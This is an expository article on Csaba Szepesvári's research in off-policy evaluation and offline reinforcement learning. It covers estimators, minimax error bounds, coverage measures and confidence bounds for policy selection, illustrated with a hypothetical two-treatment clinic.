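# Csaba Szepesvári's research on off-policy evaluation and offline reinforcement learning

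## Why policies are evaluated from logged data before they are used

Off-policy evaluation is the problem of predicting how well a decision rule would perform, using records of decisions that some other rule made. It is needed when trying out the new rule is too risky or is forbidden. *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (Li, Munos and Szepesvári, 2014) gives three examples: an untested rule for flying a helicopter may crash it, a new rule for displaying advertisements may ruin a website for its users, and law or ethics may forbid trying a new treatment on patients. Records of past decisions usually exist in such cases, and the practical question is how far they can replace a trial.

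Another option is to use a simulator. Reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn to act from rewards, has had many of its successes in simulators, where a failed experiment wastes only computing time. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that this stops working when people are part of the system. Accurate simulators of patients or students are hard to build, so the program would have to experiment on real ones, and its worst experiments tend to come early, before it has learned much. Collecting records of normal operation avoids this risk because it doesn't change how anyone makes decisions.

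Csaba Szepesvári, one of the 2014 authors, is a professor of computing science at the University of Alberta and a Fellow of Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute. Undated profiles, Amii's *Csaba Szepesvári* and the University of Alberta's *Csaba Szepesvari*, also list him as leader of the Foundations team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He did much of the work below with DeepMind colleagues, including András György, who has been there since 2018 according to BME's *András György*, and Dale Schuurmans, whom the University of Toronto's *Distinguished Lecture Series* lists as a research director.

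### A clinic with two treatments

A hypothetical clinic has seen 1,000 patients, half with a mild form of an illness and half with a severe form. For each patient, a doctor chose treatment A or B and later noted whether the patient recovered. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or *context*. Here the actions are the treatments, and the context is the severity of the illness. The *value* of a policy is the average reward from following it. Recovery counts as a reward of 1 and failure as 0, so the value here is a recovery rate. This is a *contextual bandit*, a one-step decision problem, because the doctor makes one choice per patient and sees a reward only for the chosen treatment.

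The doctors' habit was to give B to 10% of the mild cases and 80% of the severe ones. That habit is the *logging policy*, and it produced these *logged data*:

| Severity | Treatment | Patients | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | A | 450 | 360 (80%) |
| Mild | B | 50 | 45 (90%) |
| Severe | A | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Severe | B | 400 | 200 (50%) |

Someone proposes giving B to everybody. This is the *target policy*, the one whose value the clinic wants to know. If the table reflects the true recovery rates, that value is 70%, halfway between 90% and 50%.

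Averaging the logged rewards doesn't give that answer. The mean over all 1,000 patients is 63.5%, which is the value of what the doctors already do. The mean over only the 450 patients who received B is 54%, while the same calculation for A gives 71%. A manager comparing those two figures would drop B, even though B does better with both mild and severe patients. B's average is lower because the doctors tended to give B to the severe cases. A million more records collected the same way would make the two percentages more precise but just as misleading.

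The standard repair is to reweight the records. An *importance weight* is the target policy's probability of a logged action divided by the logging policy's probability of it. A mild patient on B gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, a severe patient on B gets 1/0.8 = 1.25, and everyone on A gets 0. The weighted recoveries add up to 45 × 10 + 200 × 1.25 = 700, or 70% of 1,000 patients. (The sum comes out exactly because the invented records match the true rates exactly. A real sample would scatter around 70%.)

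This works only if the clinic knows the logging probabilities, and Li and colleagues assume that it does. The assumption is often fair on a website, because software made the choice with a random-number generator. Jiang and Xie note that operators of such systems often add a little uniform randomness so that the records will be usable later. The assumption is less safe for doctors. If they also considered how ill a patient looked, and nobody wrote that down, severity alone doesn't determine the probabilities and the bias from hard cases returns.

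### Actions missing from the records

Now suppose the doctors never gave B to a mild patient. The importance weight would require dividing by zero, and switching to another method would not help. Consider two clinics that differ only in that B cures every mild patient in the first and none in the second. Both produce the same records with the same probabilities, so any method must return the same estimates in both. Yet the value of giving B to everyone is 75% in the first clinic and 25% in the second. An estimate of 50% is off by 25 points in either clinic, and more records from these doctors would not reduce this error. Li and colleagues turn this argument into a lower bound on the error of every estimator.

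Rare actions cause a milder version of the same problem. If the logging policy picks an action with probability p, the chance that n records do not include it is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, that chance is 37% after 100 records and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000.

*Coverage* is the extent to which the logged data contain the situations and actions that other policies would reach. Where data are missing, only an assumption can take their place. For example, the clinic might assume that B beats A by the same margin in mild patients as in severe ones, which may be medically sound but does not come from the records.

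### Decisions over many steps

Many treatments run over several visits, and today's dose affects the patient's condition at the next visit. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a many-step problem of this kind in which each action affects both the reward and the next state, and the current state contains everything relevant to predicting what follows. The *horizon* is the number of steps over which rewards count, and the value of a policy becomes its average total reward over those steps. Some papers consider problems with no fixed last step and instead multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9, rewards much beyond ten or twenty steps hardly matter.

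Importance weights now multiply along the whole sequence of visits. Jiang and Xie show how poorly this can work, using an MDP with one state and two actions. The logging policy picks each action with probability 1/2, and the target policy always takes the first. Each step where the logged action matches the target policy's has weight 2, so a ten-step record that matches at every step has weight 1,024, and only one record in 1,024 does. Yet the problem is trivially easy, since half of all logged steps show the first action in the only state.

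Evaluation from logged data is still possible with a *value function*, which gives the expected future reward from each state, or from each state and action, under a policy. This function is recursive, since the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the (discounted) expected value of the state it leads to. A single logged visit can therefore help evaluate any policy that would take the same action for a patient in the same condition, whatever the patient's earlier history. When there are too many states to treat separately, the learner fits the value function from a restricted class, such as weighted sums of chosen features. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true value function belongs to that class.

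Coverage then concerns states and actions rather than whole histories. It is usually measured by *concentrability*, the largest ratio, over all policies, between how often a policy visits a state and action and how often they appear in the data. In the original clinic, a one-step example, giving B to everyone makes "mild patient, treatment B" half of all cases, but it is only 5% of the records. The ratio is 10, and no other policy or combination of patient and treatment gives a larger one. If no mild patient had received B, the ratio would be infinite. Requiring a small ratio for every policy is a strong condition. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, gives the example of the board game Go, where almost every position can be reached by some policy, so even with data spread evenly over positions, the ratio grows with the number of positions. Some results therefore require coverage of only a single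 good policy.

### Evaluating, choosing and learning

In the abstract of his talk *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, Szepesvári (2020) distinguishes predicting the value of a given policy from "batch policy optimization", which is finding a good policy from logged data. Batch policy optimization is also called *offline reinforcement learning*, particularly when there are many steps. Much of the talk is about an intermediate task, picking the best policy from a short list of candidates.

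A wrong estimate of one policy's value leads the clinic to misjudge one proposal. If the new rule's true value is 55% and the estimate is 70%, adopting it leads to 85 fewer recoveries per thousand patients than the doctors' habit. A clinic that wrongly rejects a policy with a true value of 70% misses out on 65 recoveries per thousand, and probably never finds out.

Choosing from a list adds a trap, because the highest estimate is disproportionately likely to be a lucky one. Suppose twenty candidates all have a true value of 60%, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the twenty will average about 79%. If some estimates are noisier than others, the noisy ones win more than their share, and with importance weights those tend to belong to the policies least like the logging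 policy. (Choosing is more forgiving in one respect: an error common to all the candidates leaves their order intact.)

In learning, the candidates are all the policies the learner can represent. With two actions and twenty contexts, there are 2²⁰ deterministic policies, more than a million. Searching for the highest estimate among them will favour policies that take poorly covered actions, because the largest overestimates occur there. Li and colleagues nonetheless remark that learning often reduces to evaluation, provided that the class of policies isn't too complex. Jiang and Xie report that industrial contextual-bandit systems work this way, maximising the estimated value over the class and then checking the winner on held-out records. When decisions span many steps, the importance weights multiply and this approach needs much more data. A common way to avoid choosing overestimated policies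 is *pessimism*, which ranks policies by a cautious lower estimate of their value, so that a policy relying on rarely recorded actions scores badly until there is evidence for it.

A cautious estimate requires a measure of uncertainty, and the clinic needs that measure even when it is judging only one proposal. If the clinic had records for 100 patients instead of 1,000, only about five would be mild patients on B, each with a weight of 10. One fewer recovery among those five would lower the estimate from 70% to 60%, which is below the doctors' 63.5%. An estimate of 70% therefore justifies very different decisions when it is based on 100 records than when it is based on 1,000.

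In his slides for the talk, Szepesvári writes that an "estimator alone is not enough". He asks for a number, computed from the records, that lies below the true value with probability at least 1 − e⁻ˣ, where the user picks x (x = 3 gives 95%). The clinic could then adopt the new policy if that number exceeded 63.5%. This rule is meant to prevent the clinic from adopting a worse policy, even though some improvements will go unused. Such a number is hard to obtain because the textbook inequalities for averages need quantities with a known limit on their size, and importance weights have no general limit. When the two policies disagree strongly, a handful of records can carry most of the total weight.

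### Early work with Munos, Sutton and Maei

Szepesvári's early contributions started from a failure of value iteration, a classical way of computing the optimal value function by repeatedly applying the Bellman recursion. In the mid-1990s Baird, and separately Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, built tiny MDPs in which the method diverges once each result has to be fitted to a restricted class of functions, even though the class contains the true value function, a condition called realizability. Yet practitioners often found that fitted methods worked well.

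Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, set out to explain when. Their algorithm draws a sample of states from a distribution μ and simulates every action several times from each. For each action it averages the reward plus the discounted current value of the next state, and it keeps the best action's figure. It then fits a new function to those figures and repeats. For least-squares fitting, they prove that with high probability the resulting policy falls short of the optimal one, in root-mean-square terms over starting states, by at most

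2γ/(1 − γ)² × √C × d + ε.

Here d measures how far one exact step of value iteration can move a function outside the class, and ε shrinks as the sample and the number of rounds grow. The coverage term C is based on the largest ratio between the probability that any sequence of policies could put on a region of states after m steps and the probability that μ puts there. This ratio is averaged over m with weights that eventually fade. At γ = 0.9 the first factor is 180, and a C of 100 multiplies it by 10. More samples reduce only ε, so the error from d remains, magnified by poor coverage.

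Munos had used a simpler condition of this type in 2003, but it ruled out systems with deterministic transitions. The 2008 version allows some of these systems and states coverage as an explicit assumption, with a constant that appears in the guarantee. Munos and Szepesvári assumed a simulator that could produce a transition from any state on request, which let the designer choose μ, so this still wasn't a result about logged data. They also analysed a variant that reuses one batch of samples in every round, partly to address cases where the samples are given, and found no serious loss from the reuse.

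Companion work turned to logged data. Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2007) learn from a single trajectory of one fixed policy in *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration*. In *Fitted Q-iteration in continuous action-space MDPs*, from the same year, they extend the approach to continuous actions, requiring a "sufficiently rich trajectory" from another policy. No one chooses μ in that setting, so coverage depends on the data already collected.

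Temporal-difference learning adjusts the estimated value of a state towards the reward received plus the current estimate for the next state. Its target therefore moves as it learns, and on data from another policy the estimates can grow without bound. From 2008 onwards, Szepesvári, Richard Sutton and Hamid Maei introduced gradient temporal-difference methods, which descend a fixed objective instead and converge on such data when the value function is a weighted sum of features. These methods can still settle on a poor answer where the data's coverage is thin. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) report in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, a tutorial that Szepesvári co-wrote, that these more principled methods have "not yet been widely adopted", and that the algorithms in common use with neural networks have no such convergence guarantees.

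## How far an estimate of a policy's value can be off

Li and colleagues ask how small the error can get in the simplest version of the problem, with one step, no context and K actions. The logging policy picks action a with probability π_D(a), the target policy would pick it with probability π(a), and the reward for a has mean r(a) and variance σ²(a). The data are n independent records, each containing an action and its reward. An estimator's *mean squared error* is its squared error averaged over all the sets of records the logging policy could have produced. The square root of the mean squared error is a typical error in the same units as the rewards.

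### Two estimators

The *importance-weighting estimator* multiplies each logged reward by its importance weight and averages over the records:

(1/n) × Σᵢ [π(Aᵢ)/π_D(Aᵢ)] × Rᵢ.

It is right on average, so all of its error is random scatter. The *regression estimator* doesn't use the logging probabilities. It averages the recorded rewards of each action, which gives r̂(a), and then weights those averages by the target policy:

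Σₐ π(a) × r̂(a).

An action with no records gets an r̂(a) of 0.

Two quantities describe the errors, with v standing for the target policy's true value:

V₁ = Σₐ [π(a)²/π_D(a)] × σ²(a)

V₂ = Σₐ [π(a)²/π_D(a)] × r(a)² − v².

V₁ comes from noise in the rewards and is zero if each action always gives the same reward. V₂ is the variance of the weighted mean reward when the logging policy draws the action. It is usually above zero even without noise, because the records may by chance contain too many or too few of the heavily weighted actions. Li and colleagues show that importance weighting has a mean squared error of exactly (V₁ + V₂)/n, while the mean squared error of regression approaches V₁/n as the number of records, n, grows.

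Suppose there are two actions. The logging policy picks them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the target policy picks them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. Their mean rewards are 0.5 and 0.8, and the reward variance is 0.01 for each. The target policy's true value is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77. V₁ is 0.081 and V₂ is 4.59, so with 100 records the typical error is √(4.67/100), or about 0.22, for importance weighting and √(0.081/100), or about 0.03, for regression. In the long run, importance weighting needs 58 times as many records as regression for the same accuracy.

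The second action has a weight of 9 and turns up in about 10 of the 100 records, give or take 3. If it turns up 13 times, the importance-weighted estimate is about 0.98, and if it turns up 7 times, about 0.56, even when every recorded reward equals its mean. Regression avoids this error. Li and colleagues point out that it uses the same formula as importance weighting, but with the observed frequency of each action in place of its true probability. With 13 records of the second action, the weight falls from 9 to 0.9/0.13, about 6.9, which cancels the effect of the extra records. So it can be better to ignore the true probabilities even when they are available.

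V₂ also changes when the same constant is added to every reward. In the example, adding 1 raises the typical error of importance weighting from 0.22 to 0.48, even though the problem is essentially the same. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n removes this sensitivity, but Li, Munos and Szepesvári prove that this self-normalized version isn't optimal in the limit either (*Toward Minimax Off-policy Value Estimation*, 2015, the published version of the 2014 preprint).

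The same formulas cover the clinic with 1,000 patients if each pair of severity and treatment counts as one action. Li and colleagues handle contexts this way, assuming that the proportions of mild and severe cases are known. For the proposal to give B to everybody, V₁ is 0.61 and V₂ is 3.7, so the typical error is 6.6 percentage points with importance weighting and 2.5 with regression. The proposal's estimated advantage over the doctors' habit was 6.5 points, about the same as the first error and more than twice the second, so whether the records are useful evidence of that advantage depends on the estimator.

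### A lower bound for every estimator

To know whether another method can improve on V₁/n, we have to compare estimators over a whole class of problems. An estimator that always returns 0.77 is perfect in the example but useless elsewhere. Li and colleagues use the class of all problems with mean rewards between 0 and R_max and variances of at most σ²(a). The *minimax* error is the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can achieve over this class.

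One part of their lower bound concerns missing actions. For any set of actions B, the minimax mean squared error is at least

¼ × R_max² × π(B)² × (1 − π_D(B))ⁿ.

The last factor is the chance that no action in B appears in the records. When none does, identical records can come from two cases with different values, as with the two clinics, but here the values can differ by R_max × π(B). If the logging policy picks an action 1% of the time, the target policy always picks it, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, every estimator has a worst-case typical error of at least 0.30 after 100 records. After 1,000 records, this part of the bound is almost zero.

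The other part concerns noise. The 2014 preprint gave a lower bound of ¼ × V₁/n for every sample size. The published version corrects this to 0.02 × V₁/n and requires R_max to be large enough relative to the noise and the number of records. Some such condition is necessary because, if all mean rewards are known to lie in a tiny interval, an estimator can return any value in that interval and be nearly right without any data. In the limit of many records, the constant rises to 1, so V₁/n is the best possible worst-case error, and regression attains it. The error from V₂ is then avoidable. Because V₂ can be any multiple of V₁, importance weighting can be arbitrarily worse than necessary, however many records there are.

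The bound is loose at moderate sample sizes. In the two-action example with 100 records, it shows only that the typical error is at least 0.004, far below regression's typical error of 0.03.

### Where regression does worse

Regression assigns a value of zero to any action that doesn't appear in the records. This hardly matters with two actions and 100 records, because the chance that the second action never appears is about 1 in 38,000. But the error is large with many actions. Suppose there are 1,000 actions, both policies pick uniformly among them, and every action always gives a reward of 1. After 500 records, about 61% of the actions still haven't appeared, so regression estimates a value of roughly 0.39. Importance weighting gives exactly 1, the correct value, because every weight is 1.

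Li and colleagues use this construction to prove that regression's mean squared error can be at least (K − 1)/(2e) times the minimax error when n is (K − 1)/2. For 1,000 actions, that is a factor of about 184. In the published version, they prove that the factor is at most 4K² + 250, under the same condition as the noise bound. The lower bound grows in proportion to K and the upper bound in proportion to K², and in the preprint they conjecture that K is the right order. When n is no larger than √K, every estimator has an error on the scale of R_max for the worst target policy.

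Their simulations, with normally distributed rewards and 10,000 repetitions of each setting, were consistent with this. With ten actions, n times the mean squared error stayed at V₁ + V₂ for importance weighting. For regression it started high, because of the unseen actions, and fell quickly towards V₁. In a second experiment they varied K from 50 to 1,000 under uniform logging. The peak of regression's curve grew roughly in proportion to K, and the curve began to fall at about (K − 1)/2 records. In practice, anyone can check for this danger by listing the actions that have no records.

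The preprint left open whether some estimator is minimax optimal up to a universal constant, meaning one that doesn't grow with K or anything else in the problem. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits*, find one for rewards between 0 and a fixed maximum, provided that the logging probabilities are known. Their Switch estimator applies importance weighting to actions with moderate weights and uses the recorded averages for a set S of actions whose weights exceed a threshold. Its mean squared error is at most

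3 × r_max² × { π(S)² + (1/n) × Σ π(a)²/π_D(a) },

where the sum runs over the actions outside S. A convex optimisation finds a threshold that makes this as small as possible up to a constant, and a matching lower bound holds at every sample size. For actions above the threshold the records are so scarce that simply guessing 0 would give the same rate.

To separate the methods, Ma and colleagues simulated a problem with k actions, coin-flip rewards, a uniform target policy and n = 1.5k records. The logging policy chose each of √k actions with probability 1/k². As k grew, the mean squared error did not shrink for regression, fell like 1/√n for importance weighting, and fell like 1/n for Switch.

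This only partly answers the 2014 question. Ma and colleagues allow every reward distribution on the interval, and they acknowledge that the classes in the earlier work, which also limit the variances, are finer. In the two-action example, 100 records are already enough for their rule to make S empty, so Switch becomes plain importance weighting, with its error of 0.22. This doesn't contradict their result, because if the rewards had been coin flips with the same means, the typical error would have been about 0.11 for regression and 0.24 for importance weighting, a modest constant factor. The actual rewards are much less noisy, but Switch doesn't exploit that. Neither paper offers an estimator that exploits low noise and is also optimal up to a universal constant.

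Ma and colleagues also consider the case where the logging probabilities are unknown, as they may be when doctors made the decisions. Any estimator can then have a mean squared error larger than that of the best estimator that knows them, by a factor nearly proportional to the number of actions the target policy uses. Regression does not need the probabilities, and its error is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible without them.

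### From one step to many

Li and colleagues extend their results to MDPs by treating a whole trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions, as a single action. The formulas carry over, with the number of trajectories replacing K. With two states, two actions and ten steps, the factor K in regression's guarantee becomes 2¹¹ × 2¹⁰, about two million. They show that in some cases an exponential dependence on the horizon is unavoidable for this estimator. Exponential dependence can also arise when learning a policy.

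The usual solution is *function approximation*, which means fitting a value function from a restricted class. The results then depend heavily on realizability, the assumption that the class contains the true value function, which rarely holds exactly in practice. In *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023) study how much error this causes even with unlimited data. They measure it with the *approximation factor*, the error of the learner's value function divided by the error of the best function in the class. A factor of 1 means that the learner's function is as accurate as the best one in the class. With a factor of 20, a class whose best function is within 1 point of the truth may yield an estimate that is 20 points off.

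In their setting, each record contains a state, a reward and the next state. The transitions follow the target policy, but the starting states come from a distribution μ that may differ from the distribution of states the policy visits. The learner estimates a state's value as a weighted sum of its features, φ(s)ᵀθ. In some cases it sees only the features, so it can't distinguish between states that share the same ones. They call this *aliasing*.

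A two-state example from their proofs shows the difficulty. State 1 gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 2, which gives 0 forever, so the true values are 1 and 0. The only feature equals 1 in both states, so the learner can only output a single constant. Half of the records start in each state, and γ is 0.9. The data therefore contain rewards of 1 and 0 equally often, always with the same feature. A different process, in which both states give a reward of 1 with probability ½ at every step and 0 otherwise, would produce identical data. In that second process the constant 5 is exactly right, and any other output has an infinite approximation factor. In the first process, the best constant is 0.5, with a root-mean-square error of 0.5, while the constant 5 has an error of about 4.5, which is about 9 times as large.

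How large the factor can get depends on how one measures error. If 99% of the records start in state 1, the factor for root-mean-square error over the data rises to about 90, and it grows without limit as that share approaches 100%. The factor for the largest error at any state rises only to 19.8 and cannot exceed 2/(1 − γ), which is 20. Although the largest error is the stricter measure, its factor is smaller because the comparison is also stricter. The largest error can be small only if the class fits every state well, including those that rarely appear in the data.

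For the general case, Amortila and colleagues analyse least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD), an algorithm that solves Aθ = b. A is the average of φ(s)(φ(s) − γφ(s′))ᵀ over the data, where s′ is the next state, and b is the average of φ(s) times the reward. Write σ for the smallest singular value of A, and λ for the same quantity after rescaling the features to have unit covariance. A third number, q, measures how far errors at poorly covered next states can feed back into the fit (it is the size of the operator that takes one transition and then projects onto the features). The optimal factors are then as follows, up to constants where they are large:

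| States in the data | What the learner sees | Root-mean-square error over the data | Largest error at any state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some may be missing | States or only features | √(1 + (γq/λ)²) | 1 + (1 + γ)/σ |
| All | Only features | √(1 + (γq/λ)²) | 2/(1 − γ) |
| All | States | 1 | 1 |

(The summary table in the paper prints 1/(2(1 − γ)) for one entry, but its theorems prove 2/(1 − γ).)

LSTD attains the factors that involve λ or σ. Both q and λ matter for the root-mean-square error, since Amortila and colleagues construct problems in which only one of them is harmless and every estimator has an infinite factor. The matrix A comes from one particular algorithm, but it limits all the others too. In their construction, A is zero when every function the learner can represent is among the value functions that the data cannot tell apart, so the data provide no basis for choosing one over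 another.

When the data cover every state but only the features are visible, LSTD can still diverge, but a different method achieves a factor of 2/(1 − γ). It groups states that have the same features, treats each group as one state, and estimates the groups' rewards and the transitions between them. It needs far more data, because the amount required grows with the number of groups. When the data instead follow the target policy's long-run distribution, a classical result of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy limits LSTD's root-mean-square factor to 1/√(1 − γ²), which is about 2.3 at γ = 0.9.

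### Coverage when realizability holds

Those factors apply to estimates of the whole value function. A clinic comparing two policies needs only each policy's average value over the starting states, which is easier to estimate. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for linear classes, assuming realizability. Most earlier analyses also assumed *Bellman completeness*, which requires that applying one step of the target policy's Bellman recursion to any function in the class gives another function in the class. This is much stronger than realizability, which concerns only one function.

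For the version of LSTD that works with states and actions, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the error is, up to a constant and terms that shrink faster,

V_max/(1 − γ) × √(C × log(1/δ)/n).

V_max is the largest possible total reward and C is a new measure of coverage. The calculation of C starts from the average features under the target policy at the first step. It repeatedly applies the best linear predictor of the next features from the current ones, then takes the discounted average of the results. C measures how well the features in the data cover that average. The linear predictor may be wrong about where the policy really goes, but LSTD in effect relies on it, so the data must cover the predicted path. Under Bellman completeness, the predicted and actual paths coincide and C becomes the standard measure of coverage.

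An older candidate for this role was 1/σ. Multiplying every feature by 10 makes 1/σ a hundred times smaller, although the data are the same, and leaves C unchanged. In a one-step problem with a separate feature for each action, C is Σ π(a)²/π_D(a), which is V₁ with every variance set to 1. For the clinic, C is 5.6 and the concentrability is 10. C is smaller because it averages over the target policy's cases, while concentrability takes the worst one.

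Nonlinear classes are harder, and earlier guarantees for them generally required Bellman completeness and grew with the size of the class. Li and Jiang (2026), in *Q-MMR*, remove both requirements for problems with a fixed horizon H. (This is Xiang Li, not Lihong Li of the 2014 paper.) Their method gives each record its own weight at each step, working forward from the first. At step h it looks for weights under which every function in the class has the same average over two sets of points: the logged states and actions, with the new weights, and the same states with the target policy's actions, with the weights from step h − 1. The estimate is the weighted sum of the logged rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ its error is at most the total remaining mismatch plus

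Σₕ ‖wₕ‖ × V_max × √(2 log(2(H + 1)/δ)/n),

where ‖wₕ‖ is the root-mean-square weight at step h and the sum starts at h = 0, where all weights are 1.

The size of the function class doesn't appear in the bound. The weights at each step depend only on what happened up to that step, so the reward and next state that follow are fresh noise, and that noise has to average out for only one function, the true value function. Realizability ensures that the matching step covers this function. The bound can also be computed from the records, given the range of the rewards.

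For linear classes, the method is the same as fitted Q-evaluation, which repeatedly fits the Bellman recursion by least squares and has long been known to diverge in some cases. Without Bellman completeness, the weights may therefore grow exponentially with the horizon even when the data cover every feature direction, and the bound grows with them. Li and Jiang also require independent trajectories, which excludes data from a policy that adapted during collection.

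The bound can be wide even with one step and moderate weights. For the clinic's 1,000 records, with each pair of severity and treatment kept separate, the method gives the same 70% estimate as regression. The root-mean-square weight is 2.4, and the 95% confidence bound on the error is about 32 points either way, although the typical error is about 2.5 points.

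## Confidence bounds and the choice among candidate policies

Suppose the clinic can adopt only one of several proposals. Ilja Kuzborskij, Claire Vernade, András György and Szepesvári (2021) study this choice for contextual bandits in the paper behind Szepesvári's 2020 talk. Because the highest estimate is often inflated by chance, they score each candidate by a lower confidence bound, computed from the same logged data, and pick the highest score. To be picked, a candidate therefore needs enough relevant records as well as a high estimate.

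One of their simulations shows the problem. The task had five possible labels, and an "ideal" policy chose the right one 97% of the time. Its estimated value from 5,000 records averaged 0.97. Another candidate, trained to maximise that same estimate, scored a perfect 1.00. Anyone choosing by the estimate would have picked this second policy, although a high score is weak evidence for a policy trained to get it.

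### The self-normalized estimator

The estimate in question is the *self-normalized* one, the sum of the weighted rewards divided by the total weight:

v̂ = Σ WᵢRᵢ / Σ Wᵢ.

The self-normalized estimate always stays within the range of the rewards and usually varies little. Suppose the doctors had happened to give B to 60 mild patients instead of 50, with the same 90% recovering. Plain importance weighting would estimate 79%. The self-normalized estimate would be 790/1,100, or about 72%, because the extra records also raise the total weight.

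The *effective sample size* is (Σ Wᵢ)² / Σ Wᵢ². It approximates how many records collected under the target policy would give an equally reliable estimate. For the clinic's 1,000 records, it is 178. It depends on which actions happened to be logged, so it doesn't lead directly to a guarantee.

### The lower bound

For any x of at least 2, the bound of Kuzborskij and colleagues holds with probability at least 1 − 2e⁻ˣ:

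v ≥ β × (v̂ − ε) − √(x/(2n)),

where v̂ − ε and the whole right-hand side count as zero if they are negative. The last term allows for the chance that the logged contexts were unusually easy.

The margin ε allows for luck in the logged actions. It comes from the Efron-Stein inequality, which limits the variance of an estimate by the squared changes that result from redrawing one record at a time. Redrawing a record can't change the self-normalized estimate by more than that record's share of the total weight before the redraw plus its share afterwards. V is the sum of the squares of these quantities, averaged over simulated actions, and U is the average of V over everything the logging policy could have done in the same contexts. Then

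ε = √(2(V + U)(x + ½ ln(1 + V/U))).

The factor β corrects for bias. If Z is the total weight, β is 1 divided by the average of n/(Z − the largest weight), capped at 1. When the records cover the target policy, Z averages n, so β is close to 1. If no mild patient had received B, about half of the total weight would be missing. The self-normalized estimate would be 50%, the recovery rate of severe patients alone. But β would be about ½, and the product, 25%, is the true value in the worst case, where B cures no mild patient.

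V, U and β don't depend on the rewards, so the clinic can estimate them by simulation. It holds the logged contexts fixed, repeatedly draws new actions from the logging policy, recomputes the weights and averages the results until the simulation error is small enough. This requires the logging probability of every action in every logged context, but the clinic doesn't have to tune a cut-off for large weights.

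The guarantee is very cautious. At 95% confidence, ε is about 46 points for the clinic and the context term is 4, so the estimate of 70% gives a lower bound of only 19%, although the estimate is typically off by about 3 points. It would take about 60,000 records for the bound to exceed the doctors' 63.5%. Even if the two policies were identical, the bound with 10,000 records would be 9 points below the estimate, while Hoeffding's standard inequality for averages would give a margin of about 1 point.

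### The selection experiments

Kuzborskij and colleagues turned classification tasks into bandit problems. The context is an item, the action is a label, and the reward is 1 for the right label and 0 for any other. The logging policy was systematically wrong on two labels.

They first tested how tight the bounds were on 10,000 synthetic records with an effective sample size of 655. In 100 repetitions, their bound and the three other finite-sample bounds never exceeded the true value, so all four were more cautious than their stated error levels required. The new bound was considerably tighter than the others at error levels of 10% or less. They also tried an *empirical likelihood* method, whose guarantee holds only as the amount of data approaches infinity. Its lower bounds were much closer to the true value on average, but at small error levels they exceeded it more often than those levels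 allow.

The three candidates for selection were the ideal policy and two policies fitted to logged data, one by maximising the importance-weighting estimate and the other by maximising the self-normalized estimate. The table gives the chosen policy's average test reward over ten trials. The *doubly robust* estimate combines a fitted model of the rewards with importance weights that correct the model's errors.

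| Score used to choose | 5,000 records | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bound | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Bound for smoothed importance weighting | 0.710 | 0.837 | 0.900 |
| Bound for smoothed doubly robust estimate | no choice possible | 0.837 | 0.941 |
| Doubly robust estimate, no bound | 0.896 | 0.871 | 0.951 |
| Empirical likelihood | 0.844 | 0.819 | 0.883 |

With 5,000 records, the bound for smoothed importance weighting did worse than the doubly robust estimate without a bound, so using a bound doesn't by itself ensure a better choice. Smoothing adds 1/√n to each logging probability to limit the weights, and the bound then subtracts the largest bias this could cause. It subtracted 0.29 for the ideal policy and 0.21 for the policy fitted by importance weighting, a large enough difference to rank the worse policy first on average. In the new bound, β stayed above 0.94 for all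 three candidates.

Ranking the candidates took far less data than guaranteeing an improvement over the logging policy. The new bound for the ideal policy averaged about 0.26 with 5,000 records and 0.61 with 20,000. If the five labels are equally common, the logging policy is right about 59% of the time, so the bound would have justified replacing it only with the largest sample.

On eight real datasets with 1,484 to 28,056 records, the policies chosen using the new bound earned 0.90 to 0.91, roughly the estimated value of the ideal policy. Those chosen using the doubly robust estimate earned between 0.21 and 0.91. But at least one of the smoothed bounds did about as well as the new one on six of the eight datasets. The new bound was clearly ahead only on OptDigits and SatImage, where the error level had been loosened from 1% to 5% because every bound was vacuous at 1%.

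The authors ran only ten trials per setting and knew the logging probabilities exactly. Including an ideal policy also makes the choice easier than it would be among several mediocre ones. The theorem assumes fixed candidates, so it covers the two fitted policies only if they were fitted on other records.

### The correction of March 2022

The original theorem allowed any rewards between 0 and 1. Its proof relied on Harris' inequality, which concerns two functions of the same independent random numbers. If one function never decreases as those numbers grow and the other never increases, the mean of their product is at most the product of their means. Szepesvári and his co-authors applied this to the sum of the weighted rewards and to 1/Z. But the logged action determines both the weight and the reward, so a larger weight can come with a smaller reward, and the sum need not rise with the weights.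 They corrected the proof in March 2022, though the abstract in the conference proceedings still mentions Harris' inequality.

The repaired proof assumes that each context has exactly one correct action, which earns 1, while every other action earns 0. Only the correct action's weight can then contribute to the estimate, so the proof can treat that weight as a constant in each context. Classification fits this assumption. In the clinic example, a patient might recover under either treatment or under neither, so the corrected theorem doesn't apply, and the figures above show only how large the terms are.

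The repair also makes β smaller, because its formula now leaves out the largest weight. For the ideal policy with 5,000 synthetic records, β fell from 0.988 to 0.958. It fell most on Yeast, the smallest real dataset, from 0.815 to 0.564 for the policy fitted with the self-normalized estimate. This didn't change which policy was chosen, because ε for that policy was about 3 and its bound was already zero. Kuzborskij and colleagues report that none of their experimental results changed.

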